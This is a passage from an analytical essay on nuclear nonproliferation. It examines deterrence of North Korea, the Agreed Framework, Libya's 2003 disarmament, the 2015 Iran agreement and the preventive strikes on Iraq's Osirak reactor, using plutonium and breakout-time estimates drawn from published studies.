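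Critics of deterrence argue that North Korea dared to make these conventional attacks because its bombs discouraged retaliation. This is plausible, but North Korea took similar risks long before it had a bomb. In 1968 it seized an American navy ship, the *Pueblo*. According to documents at the National Security Archive, Lyndon Johnson's government considered a blockade, ground attacks and nuclear weapons, but used none of them. North Korea's artillery near Seoul seems to have given it much of the same protection from retaliation before it had nuclear weapons. Those weapons may make it bolder still, especially the smaller ones it has developed for battlefield use.

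### Proposals for steadier deterrence

In *Some Nuclear Ground Rules for Kim Jong Un* (August 2017), James Acton argued that the United States should keep disarmament as a formal goal but stop treating it as a practical policy. He thought a preventive strike so dangerous that "no sane politician would authorize one". He also thought that a freeze on testing, which he had recommended seven months earlier, was worth less now that North Korea had advanced so far. He proposed that the two countries agree on basic rules to keep a crisis from escalating.

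Agreeing on rules with a nuclear North Korea would reduce a danger that exists whether or not the United States recognises North Korea's status. One objection is that an agreement rewards North Korea for breaking the NPT and may encourage others to do the same. But the United States and the Soviet Union made similar arrangements during the Cold War without either approving of the other's weapons.

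The Quincy Institute's more detailed proposal would reserve the threat of overwhelming punishment for an invasion or a nuclear attack. To deter smaller attacks, the allies would rely on denial, which here means strengthening bases and missile defences so that an attack would fail. If such an attack came, they would retaliate only in proportion. South Korea would give up its plans for pre-emptive strikes, and joint exercises would concentrate on defence. The allies would also offer sanctions relief in return for limits on North Korea's arsenal.

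The argument is that North Korea's leaders will accept casualties to show that they cannot be intimidated, whereas South Korea has a rich economy to lose within artillery range of the border. The brief cites an estimate by RAND, an American research institute, that a dozen artillery pieces could destroy one large factory in the border city of Paju and cause about $9 billion of damage. South Korea may therefore hesitate to carry out the massive retaliation it threatens, and North Korea knows this.

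That estimate is also a problem for the Quincy Institute's plan. If a dozen guns can do so much damage, South Korea cannot rely on defence alone to make a North Korean attack fail, and missile defences are poorly suited to stopping large numbers of cheap shells. South Korea also adopted its present strategy because many people in Seoul and Washington thought its more restrained strategy before 2010 had invited attack. North Korea has not carried out an attack on the scale of the sinking of the *Cheonan* since then, though it has also had other reasons for caution.

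The case for abandoning pre-emption is stronger than the case for relying on denial. South Korea can't be sure of finding every weapon before launch, so pre-emption offers it limited protection. It also gives Kim a reason to fire early, before he loses his weapons. South Korea could give up the plan to strike first and keep the ability to retaliate, but North Korea might not believe the change while the same missiles remained in place.

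## Agreements that traded a programme for benefits

North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994, Libya began handing over its nuclear equipment at the end of 2003, and Iran cut back its enrichment under a 2015 agreement. Each did so in return for benefits from governments that had been threatening or punishing it. All three agreements worked at first but later broke down, though Libya's did so only after its programme was gone.

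### Why such bargains are hard to keep

In these agreements, one government promises not to build a weapon, and the other side promises to provide benefits and not to attack. No court can enforce either promise. The disarming state may move the work to a secret plant, so other governments insist on inspections. The other side can stop the benefits, or even attack, once the state has given up the programme and lost its best means of retaliating.

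A model by Spaniel (2019) shows how a bargain can survive the second danger. If the benefits arrive continuously, the other side has a reason to keep providing them, because the state will start building if they stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb is worth 100 to a state and would cost 40 to build. Benefits worth a little over 60 in total are enough to make the state hold off. Now suppose that it dismantles everything, so that starting again would cost 110. Building would then cost more than the bomb is worth, so the other side could end the benefits without prompting the state to build. A state that foresees this will try to keep part of its programme, which also makes cheating easier.

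*Cooperative Counterproliferation with Allies and Rivals*, which draws on the negotiations with South Korea and Iran, similarly finds that promises of continuing cooperation have worked better than one-time rewards.

In a theory published in 2018, the political scientists Bas and Coe argue that a deal is possible only if both sides would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. They expect deals early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when other governments think it is close to success, but not in between. The threat of sanctions is enough to enforce an early deal. A late deal depends on the threat of immediate attack but must also offer the state more, which gives its government a reason to hold out. If an early deal is worth 20 to the government and a late one 50, and it thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the late deal unharmed, holding out is worth 30, so it will turn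 down the early deal. Bas and Coe found support for these predictions in the record of past deals.

The major powers can make bargains easier to enforce by acting together. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce states that stayed outside the NPT or broke it. They could do this because most other states complied voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits. A state facing both superpowers could not easily turn to one for help against the other. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, reports the historian Leopoldo Nuti's objection that this neglects the wider Cold War. Nuti stresses Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany, and the arrival of nuclear parity, which pushed the superpowers to stabilise Europe. If he is right, the cooperation came from circumstances that have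 since passed. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is now eroding that cooperation.

### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, four months after Clinton's advisers had discussed bombing Yongbyon. North Korea shut down its 5-megawatt reactor and its reprocessing plant and stopped building the 50-megawatt and 200-megawatt reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze and the 8,000 spent fuel rods that North Korea had unloaded that spring. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, North Korea also agreed to take steps to carry out its 1992 joint declaration with South Korea on keeping the peninsula free of nuclear weapons. The two Koreas had promised in that declaration to have no enrichment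 plants.

In return, an international consortium would build North Korea two light-water reactors by 2003. Their combined output would be about 2,000 megawatts, about eight times what the three reactors North Korea gave up would have produced. Until the first one was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons, and both governments agreed to move towards normal relations. These terms were generous, as Bas and Coe would expect of a late deal made under threat of war.

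Under the Agreed Framework, neither side had to give up everything at once. North Korea could put off both dismantling its plants and the special inspection of the suspected waste sites for at least five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). It had to satisfy the inspectors before the key nuclear parts of the new reactors arrived, and finish dismantling the old reactors by the time the new ones were complete. Each government could therefore stop if the other did, but one late step delayed all the later ones. The deal was also politically weak in Washington. It relied on a letter of assurance from Clinton, as the text in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* shows, and the Senate never ratified it as a treaty.

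Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks later, and many of them disliked the deal. One complaint was that light-water reactors also make plutonium. In April 2000 a House committee claimed that the new reactors could supply enough plutonium for 65 bombs a year. Albright and Higgins (2000) set out to correct this in *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. The claim was misleading because North Korea would have needed imported fuel, and inspectors would have noticed if it shut the reactors down early to remove plutonium suited to weapons.

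North Korea and the United States both caused delays. North Korea objected for months to a South Korean reactor design. In September 1996 a North Korean submarine carrying commandos ran aground in South Korea, which held up the project again. The US Congress was slow to release money for the oil, so deliveries were irregular, and the United States did not ease most of its trade restrictions until 2000. KEDO, the consortium building the reactors, poured the first concrete in August 2002, when the first reactor was supposed to be nearly finished.

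In 1998 American officials leaked a suspicion that North Korea was hiding a reactor underground at Kumchang-ri. The United States negotiated access, and its inspectors found a grid of tunnels unsuited to a reactor. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, recounts this in 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015) and adds that the leaks weakened the deal even though the suspicion was wrong. North Korea also tested a long-range missile over Japan that year. The deal did not cover missiles, but the test made it harder for American politicians to defend normal relations.

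### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The freeze kept North Korea from separating the plutonium in its stored fuel rods, about 20 to 28 kg, but this was only a delay because the plutonium already existed. It also kept the reactors from making more plutonium for eight years, and North Korea permanently lost that production.

*Beyond the Agreed Framework* (Sokolski 2002) reprints the CIA's estimates of plutonium production, which are about 6 kg a year for the small reactor and 275 kg a year for the two larger ones together. The table multiplies these rates by years of operation and, like Sokolski, assumes 5 kg per bomb. For the 50-megawatt reactor alone, it uses 45 kg a year, the middle of Fischer's range.

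| What North Korea would have run from late 1994 to late 2002 | Plutonium | Bombs |
|---|---|---|
| The small reactor at 70% of capacity | 34 kg | 7 |
| The small reactor at full capacity | 48 kg | 10 |
| The small reactor for eight years and the 50-megawatt reactor for four, both at 70% | 160 kg | 32 |
| The small reactor for eight years and both larger ones for two, all at full capacity | 598 kg | 120 |

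The last row is similar to the estimate that officials quoted most often. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, said that without the deal North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. To build that many, North Korea would have had to finish both larger reactors and run them almost perfectly. IAEA staff noticed in 1994 that the 50-megawatt reactor lacked critical parts, and the 200-megawatt reactor still had no complete outer walls in 2002. The third row seems more realistic, though it assumes that North Korea could have obtained the missing parts by 1998.

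North Korea never finished either reactor after the deal collapsed. Eight years of neglect may have ruined them, in which case the freeze kept limiting the arsenal long after it ended. Or North Korea may never have been able to finish them, in which case the first two rows are more accurate. Even another 34 to 48 kg would have roughly doubled the plutonium stock that SIPRI estimates today.

Sokolski thought the freeze was worth much less than this. He argued that North Korea already had at least one bomb and could make as many as 30 from uranium before 2009, whether or not the freeze continued. He saw only a "faint" difference between 20 to 40 weapons and more than 100. His forecast for uranium was far too high, since common estimates put the whole arsenal at ten to twenty warheads in early 2016. The difference also matters if the aim is to limit a programme's size, because a larger arsenal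 is harder to destroy in a first strike and leaves more weapons to sell or lose control of.

### Who broke the deal

American intelligence agencies concluded in the summer of 2002 that North Korea had a secret enrichment programme, most likely begun in the late 1990s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The CIA told Congress that North Korea had sought centrifuge materials in large quantities in 2001 and was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In October an American envoy confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. The Americans said the officials had admitted to the programme, which North Korea later denied.

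The estimate was right about North Korea's intention but less reliable about the plant. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that the effort had continued. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, which ended the doubt about enrichment. Nobody outside the country knows whether this was the 2002 programme or a later one.

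In November 2002 KEDO suspended the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT, restarted the reactor and reprocessed the stored fuel. By 2004 American officials thought the fuel might have supplied several bombs. The Congressional Research Service reported their figure as six to eight in January 2005, and its June 2005 briefing gave four to six.

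The United States said North Korea had broken the deal by buying equipment for a second route to a bomb after promising to keep the peninsula free of nuclear weapons. North Korea said the United States had already broken its own promises. The reactors were years late, and the two countries still did not have normal relations. George W. Bush had also named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, after Clinton had promised not to threaten it with nuclear weapons.

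Lewis's 38 North article takes a position between these. He accepts that the secret programme violated both sides' understanding of the deal and has no doubt it was meant for weapons. But North Korea had observed the plutonium freeze, which was the deal's main purpose, and the Bush administration could have preserved the freeze while negotiating over enrichment. Some officials preferred to end the arrangement. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for".

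North Korea seems to have cheated first on the most important point, since a hidden weapons plant was a more serious breach than late reactors. But the American response did more damage than the violation. The uranium plant was years from producing anything, whereas the stored plutonium was ready within months of the inspectors' departure. Clinton's officials had known something of the centrifuge work and had pressed Pakistan to stop helping, so the United States had at least one alternative to cutting off the oil.

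### Later attempts with North Korea

In September 2005 six governments (the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia) issued a joint statement in Beijing. North Korea committed to abandoning "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs" and rejoining the NPT. The United States said it had no intention of attacking, and the other five agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". A day later North Korea said it expected the reactor before it disarmed. The American action against Banco Delta Asia then gave North Korea a reason to boycott the talks.

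The talks recovered, and in February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut its reactor and readmit inspectors in return for energy aid and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. Lewis calls the deal an "off-brand Agreed Framework". The comparison is fair, except that by then North Korea had separated its plutonium and tested a bomb. The deal failed at the end of 2008 because the two sides could not agree on how inspectors would check North Korea's declaration of past work. In February 2012 North Korea agreed to suspend tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in exchange for food aid. It announced a satellite launch two weeks later, and the United States withdrew the aid.

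Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in June 2018 and signed a short statement in which Kim promised to work towards "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". The statement set no timetable, did not define denuclearization and did not provide for inspections. They met again in Hanoi in February 2019. North Korea's foreign minister said afterwards that Kim had offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon under American observation in return for relief from the parts of five UN resolutions that harmed the civilian economy. Trump said that Kim had wanted the sanctions lifted entirely, and that he had asked Kim to give up more than Yongbyon, including a second enrichment site.

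The two versions of Kim's demand are closer than they seem, because the five resolutions of 2016 and 2017 contained nearly all the trade bans that hurt North Korea's economy. Closing Yongbyon would have ended plutonium production and shut the best-known enrichment plant. Kim would have kept his finished warheads, his missiles and at least one other enrichment plant, and regained most of his export income. A government trying to limit the arsenal had reason to accept, or at least to counter with partial relief, but one that still hoped to eliminate it had reason to refuse. Officials on the two sides had not settled this beforehand, so Trump and Kim had two days to do so.

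Trump and Kim met once more, at the Korean border in June 2019, and lower-level talks that October collapsed within a day. After returning to office, Trump said several times that he wanted another meeting. Kim answered in September 2025 that he had good memories of Trump but would talk only if the United States stopped insisting on disarmament. American and allied governments formally repeated the demand for disarmament in October 2026, and North Korea dismissed it.

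### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi began seeking a bomb soon after he took power in 1969. By 2003 he had bought centrifuge parts and a warhead design from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology on the black market. His scientists could do little with them. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. By September 2004 everything it had bought from Khan was out of the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions, then restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

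People have disputed the reason ever since. Dick Cheney, then vice president, credited the invasion of Iraq and pointed out that Libya made its announcement five days after the Americans displayed the captured Saddam Hussein. Gaddafi certainly feared he might be next. But the order of events counts against the simplest version of Cheney's explanation. Gaddafi's son Seif approached British intelligence before the invasion began, and Libyan officials had already shown American and British experts the most secret parts of the programme before Saddam was captured. Seeing Saddam in captivity made Gaddafi hesitate, and Tony Blair had to reassure him by telephone before he would go ahead.

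Sanctions had been hurting Libya long before it agreed to give up its nuclear programme in 2003. It was producing half as much oil that year as at its peak in the 1970s, because it could not get the investment and equipment it needed. Its officials had been talking secretly to the Americans since 1999. Yet pressure alone did not persuade Gaddafi to stop. In late 2001 or early 2002, after years of sanctions and after the September 11 attacks had made American threats more frightening, he paid Khan at least $100 million for a complete enrichment plant.

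The secret talks best explain why Gaddafi gave way at the end of 2003. In October American and British agents seized centrifuge parts from a ship, the *BBC China*, on its way to Libya. They told the Libyans privately instead of announcing the seizure, and in November they played them a recording of Khan discussing the programme with its director. Gaddafi had feared that a confession would give his enemies a pretext for war. Now he knew that they already had the evidence and had not used it. Bush kept most of his officials, including Bolton, out of the talks, and the Israelis did not know about them. The talks would probably have achieved little without sanctions to lift and an American army in Iraq, but that pressure had existed for some time before Gaddafi conceded.

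The bargain lasted until 2011, when Gaddafi's forces were threatening to crush a rebellion in Benghazi. The United States, Britain and France led an air campaign that helped the rebels overthrow him, and they killed him that October. Britain had signed a letter in 2006 in which it and Libya promised not to use force against each other. By most participants' accounts, officials barely discussed the disarmament deal in the White House meetings before the bombing, though a few junior officials worried about the lesson for countries like Iran.

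Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, a North Korean official described the bargain with Libya as "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", National Review (2011) reported. A foreign ministry spokesman also said that "having one's own strength" was the only way to keep the peace, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The "Libya Model" and What's Next in North Korea*. Gaddafi's fall gave North Korea an argument that American negotiators found hard to answer, but it did not cause the refusal to disarm. North Korea had rejected the Libyan example long before, and had tested two bombs by then. When Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, recommended the "Libya model" in 2018, North Korea threatened to cancel the Singapore meeting.

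Keeping the programme would probably not have saved Gaddafi. Libyan leaders thought in 2003 that they were a few years from a bomb, but their engineers had never enriched uranium in their centrifuges. But for another government weighing a similar offer, it matters more that the countries that made the promise helped overthrow him within eight years.

### The Iran agreement of 2015

Iran came under pressure when an opposition group exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. It scaled back its weapons research in 2003 and suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, which broke down in 2005. For the next seven years, the Security Council imposed more sanctions while Iran kept installing centrifuges. This long middle period without a deal fits Bas and Coe's theory that deals come early or late in a programme, although terms as loose as "early" and "late" can be fitted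 to many histories afterwards.

Sanctions became much harsher in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened any bank that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's crude exports fell by about half between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank by 9 per cent between 2012 and 2014. In the summer of 2012 American officials opened secret talks with Iran in Oman. In 2013 they dropped the demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned for relief from sanctions. It is hard to say how much the sanctions, the American concession and Rouhani's election each contributed to the eventual agreement, but Iran had refused for years to negotiate on terms that ruled out enrichment.

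Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, leaving 5,060 to enrich uranium for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas. It shipped almost all its stock of enriched uranium abroad and rebuilt the core of its Arak reactor so that it would make little plutonium. IAEA inspectors could monitor the programme from the uranium mills to the centrifuge workshops.

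These limits aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which here means the time it would need, once it decided to, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration put it at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. A rough calculation shows how the year arises. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at weapons grade from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, if the plant discards waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Using the permitted 300 kg of gas would save nearly 1,000 units. If each of Iran's basic centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year, the time is

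4,400 / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.97 years

Negotiators chose a year because they thought it long enough to detect a rush to build a bomb and respond, by force if necessary. The calculation leaves out hidden plants, which the inspections were meant to find, and the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

Iranian leaders worried about the second commitment problem from the start, and asked American negotiators what would happen if a Republican became president. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to them that a future president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Obama could not get a treaty through the Senate, so he relied on sanctions waivers that a president had to keep renewing. His officials pointed out that American agreements usually survived a change of president, and that the rest of the world would blame a president who broke this one.

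Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. He objected mainly that the limits expired and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade, and then began to exceed them in steps. In April 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent. Going from there to 90 per cent takes only about 1 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent from natural uranium. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant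 quantities, whereas the 300 kg of gas allowed under the deal contained about 7 kg, less than a third of one.

The negotiators had also planned for Iranian cheating. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, any remaining party could report a serious violation, and the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that vote would restore the sanctions, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China declared the move invalid. The procedure could not make Russia or China enforce the sanctions, which matters because China buys most of Iran's oil exports.

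### What made a bargain last

If Spaniel's reasoning were the whole explanation, bargains would last longest when the disarming state kept the means to start again.

| Agreement | What the state kept | How long the main terms held |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Its reactors and spent fuel, under inspection | 8 years |
| Libya, 2003 | Nothing it could build a bomb with | 7 years |
| Iran, 2015 | About 5,000 working centrifuges | Under 3 years |

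The record does not fit the model. Libya had nothing to restart, and its bargain lasted more than twice as long as Iran's. Trump left the Iran deal even though Iran could clearly expand its programme in response, which it did. The ability to retaliate helped North Korea and Iran recover after the other side broke a promise, but it did not prevent the breach. The model assumes a government that weighs the future consistently, whereas the American government changes hands every four or eight years.

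Domestic politics better explains two of the three failures. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) also concludes from the North Korean case that these bargains are vulnerable to domestic politics. Congress disliked and never ratified Clinton's deal with North Korea or Obama's deal with Iran, and a president of the other party ended each one. Bush had better evidence of cheating than Trump did. A Republican administration negotiated the Libya deal, and its Democratic successor had no wish to undo it. That deal collapsed over a rebellion unrelated to nuclear weapons.

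The agreements held best where they covered a few large, visible activities. Inspectors could see that a reactor was shut down or count the centrifuges in a hall. The 1994 deal with North Korea failed over equipment that was small enough to hide and that inspectors had no right to search for. The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran had learned from this and included centrifuge workshops and uranium mills.

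A narrow agenda also made agreement easier. Libya made separate concessions on terrorism and on weapons after American and British officials tied UN sanctions to the first and American sanctions to the second. South Africa's white minority government, by contrast, saw no point in giving up its bombs in the 1980s to get sanctions lifted, because they would have stayed in place over apartheid. But a deal limited to nuclear work leaves every other dispute unresolved, and missile tests helped turn American politicians against both the North Korean and Iranian deals.

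Sanctions were very useful as something to trade away. Libya and Iran mainly wanted sanctions relief, and Kim asked for it at Hanoi. Sanctions have a better record in this role than as a way of making a government give in. They were not essential, though, since the 1994 deal exchanged the freeze for oil and reactors when the UN had imposed none. Whoever imposes sanctions also has to be able to lift them. After 2015 many foreign banks still avoided Iran, partly because American officials had spent years warning that the Revolutionary Guards, who remained under sanctions, were behind much of its economy. Saddam Hussein concluded in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in 1998 he stopped cooperating.

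Iran had less reason to concede again after 2018. The restored American sanctions hurt about as much as those of 2012, but Iran had now seen sanctions return while it was complying. Trump's officials kept adding to them, but the earlier inequality implies that heavier sanctions could do little once Iran expected punishment whether or not it complied.

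## What happened where force was used, from Iraq to Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants seven years after Donald Trump left the 2015 agreement that had limited them. Governments had attacked nuclear sites before, in Norway, Iraq, Iran and Syria, with very different results. A raid on Syria seems to have ended its attempt to build a reactor, but one on Iraq may have led it to start a secret weapons programme.

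### When governments attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They tested statistically what made this more likely and found support for three factors: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country with the programme, and widely differing foreign policies. The estimated effect of earlier conflict is 2.8 times its standard error, which chance alone would seldom produce. Another team later reran their data and code and got the same number, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

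Many governments that considered an attack did not launch one. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts that John F. Kennedy's officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria was unfriendly and may have wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

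Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that the prospect of retaliation does not deter governments from attacking. That is hard to reconcile with the Korean crisis of 1994, when American officials worried most about what North Korea would do to Seoul. Fuhrmann himself says elsewhere that the United States spared China and North Korea partly because it expected the consequences of a strike to be too severe. But the data he and Kreps used include plans as well as attacks, and fear of retaliation can stop a leader from ordering a strike even if it does not stop the government from planning one.

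In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps used their results to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Israel attacked thirteen years later, after exchanging direct strikes with Iran in April and October 2024. Their forecast was wrong, but the attack came only after the condition they thought necessary had been met, which fits their theory fairly well.

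### How much delay an attack buys

Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime raids modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids were less effective, because aircraft missed their targets or planners did not know where the important plants were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, but set production back by only a few months. Iranian jets attacked Iraq's main research reactor in September 1980 and did little damage.

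The finding about peacetime raids is weaker than it sounds because only two of the 16 attacks took place in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Both countries had most of their programme at one site and depended on a foreign supplier to replace what they lost. People still disagree about whether the raid on Iraq delayed its programme.

The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb. An attack at that stage is the hardest to justify in law, because nobody can show that a threat is imminent. The best chance of success in the Korean crises also came early.

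### Iraq's reactor in 1981

In the 1970s, Iraq wanted France to sell it a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a 70-megawatt research reactor known as Osirak or Osiraq. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes. According to Fuhrmann, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

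American officials later said that Iraq had no bomb when the United States went to war with it in 1991 because of the raid. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, disputes this, partly because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Estimates vary widely of how much plutonium it could have made each year if Iraq had evaded inspection. The last column uses the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium for a bomb.

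| Estimate by | Plutonium a year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, an analyst who defends the raid | 25 kg | 4 months |

Even by the CIA's estimate, Iraq would have had enough plutonium for one bomb by 1990 if the reactor had run from 1982. Reiter's argument therefore depends mainly on whether anyone would have noticed Iraq making it. French technicians worked at the reactor all the time, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every few weeks. To make plutonium for one bomb, the operators would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used far more fuel than research needed, and France could have stopped supplying it.

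Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq had kept the IAEA out for several months after the Iranian raid of 1980. Reiter answers that French technicians stayed on the site and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. He seems to have the better case. Osirak was a declared reactor where many foreigners worked, whereas the inspectors who failed to find Iraq's weapons programme in the 1980s missed plants that Iraq had not declared.

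After the raid, Saddam Hussein freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and put him to work on building a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, and Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse the plants. Iraq stayed in the NPT, so inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the new work continued elsewhere.

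Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to conclude that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. Ten years later, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb. Reiter thinks Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid, and cites an account that in December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build one. That account comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom others accused of exaggerating his role. But Saddam had said publicly in 1975 that buying the reactor was a step towards "an Arab atomic weapon", so he clearly had the ambition before he had an organised programme.

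Tamsett argues that the raid worked because enriching uranium proved too hard for Iraq to finish by 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq would have had no bomb by then anyway, because it had not solved the problems of weapon design. He also argues that Iraq was getting closer to a bomb. It had one working centrifuge in August 1990, and the former inspector David Albright estimated that it could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

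Not all of the rise in spending is evidence that the raid made Saddam more determined. Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 gave him another reason to want a bomb, and enrichment plants cost more than a reactor bought from France. Still, after Israel destroyed the reactor, which inspectors could watch, Iraq replaced it with a programme hidden from them.

### How Iraq's programme ended

In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed Iraq's known nuclear plants. Fuhrmann writes that they damaged some heavily, but that many bombs missed and other plants escaped because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed. Inspectors dismantled what remained of the nuclear programme after the war. Under the ceasefire, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors could search almost anywhere. To make Iraq comply, the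 Council kept the trade embargo it had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that the government had made no organised effort to restart it. Stopping the programme altogether was containment in its strongest sense. But Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War had given inspectors powers that few governments would accept voluntarily. The UN's sanctions on North Korea came with no such powers, so Iraq does not show that sanctions could have had the same effect there.

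Ordinary Iraqis suffered greatly under the embargo, while Saddam stayed in power throughout. By Pape's figures, it cut national income by almost half for more than five years. Many families went hungry, and hospitals and water systems damaged in the war lacked parts and supplies. From late 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, which helped, but two successive heads of its relief operation in Iraq resigned in protest at the sanctions. Nobody knows how many people died, because later surveys contradicted the one behind the most quoted estimate of child deaths.

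The United States and Britain bombed Iraq again in December 1998 after it obstructed inspectors. They said they aimed to degrade its weapons programmes, but Fuhrmann finds that they apparently hit only one plant relevant to nuclear work. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for four years. Iraq did not rebuild its nuclear programme during that time, but other governments had much less evidence about the programme than before.

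Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no stockpiles of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Earlier bombing, inspections and sanctions had already removed the danger they went to war over.

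Iraq had made the truth hard to believe. It had deceived inspectors for years, and it had destroyed chemical and biological weapons secretly in 1991 without keeping records that would satisfy them. Saddam also seems to have wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a clean inspection may then change few minds. Let *P* be the chance that someone gives to a hidden programme before the inspection, and *m* the chance that inspectors would miss it. If they find nothing, the chance should fall to

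*Pm* / (*Pm* + 1 − *P*)

An official who is 90 per cent sure that a programme exists, and thinks inspectors would miss it half the time, should still be 82 per cent sure after a search finds nothing. If he thinks they would miss it only one time in ten, he should be 47 per cent sure. Each further search that finds nothing should lower the figure again. Some critics of the war believe that no evidence would have mattered because George W. Bush had already decided to remove Saddam. Either way, the invasion showed that giving up a programme does not protect a government if its enemies won't accept the evidence.

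### Syria's reactor and Iran's centrifuges

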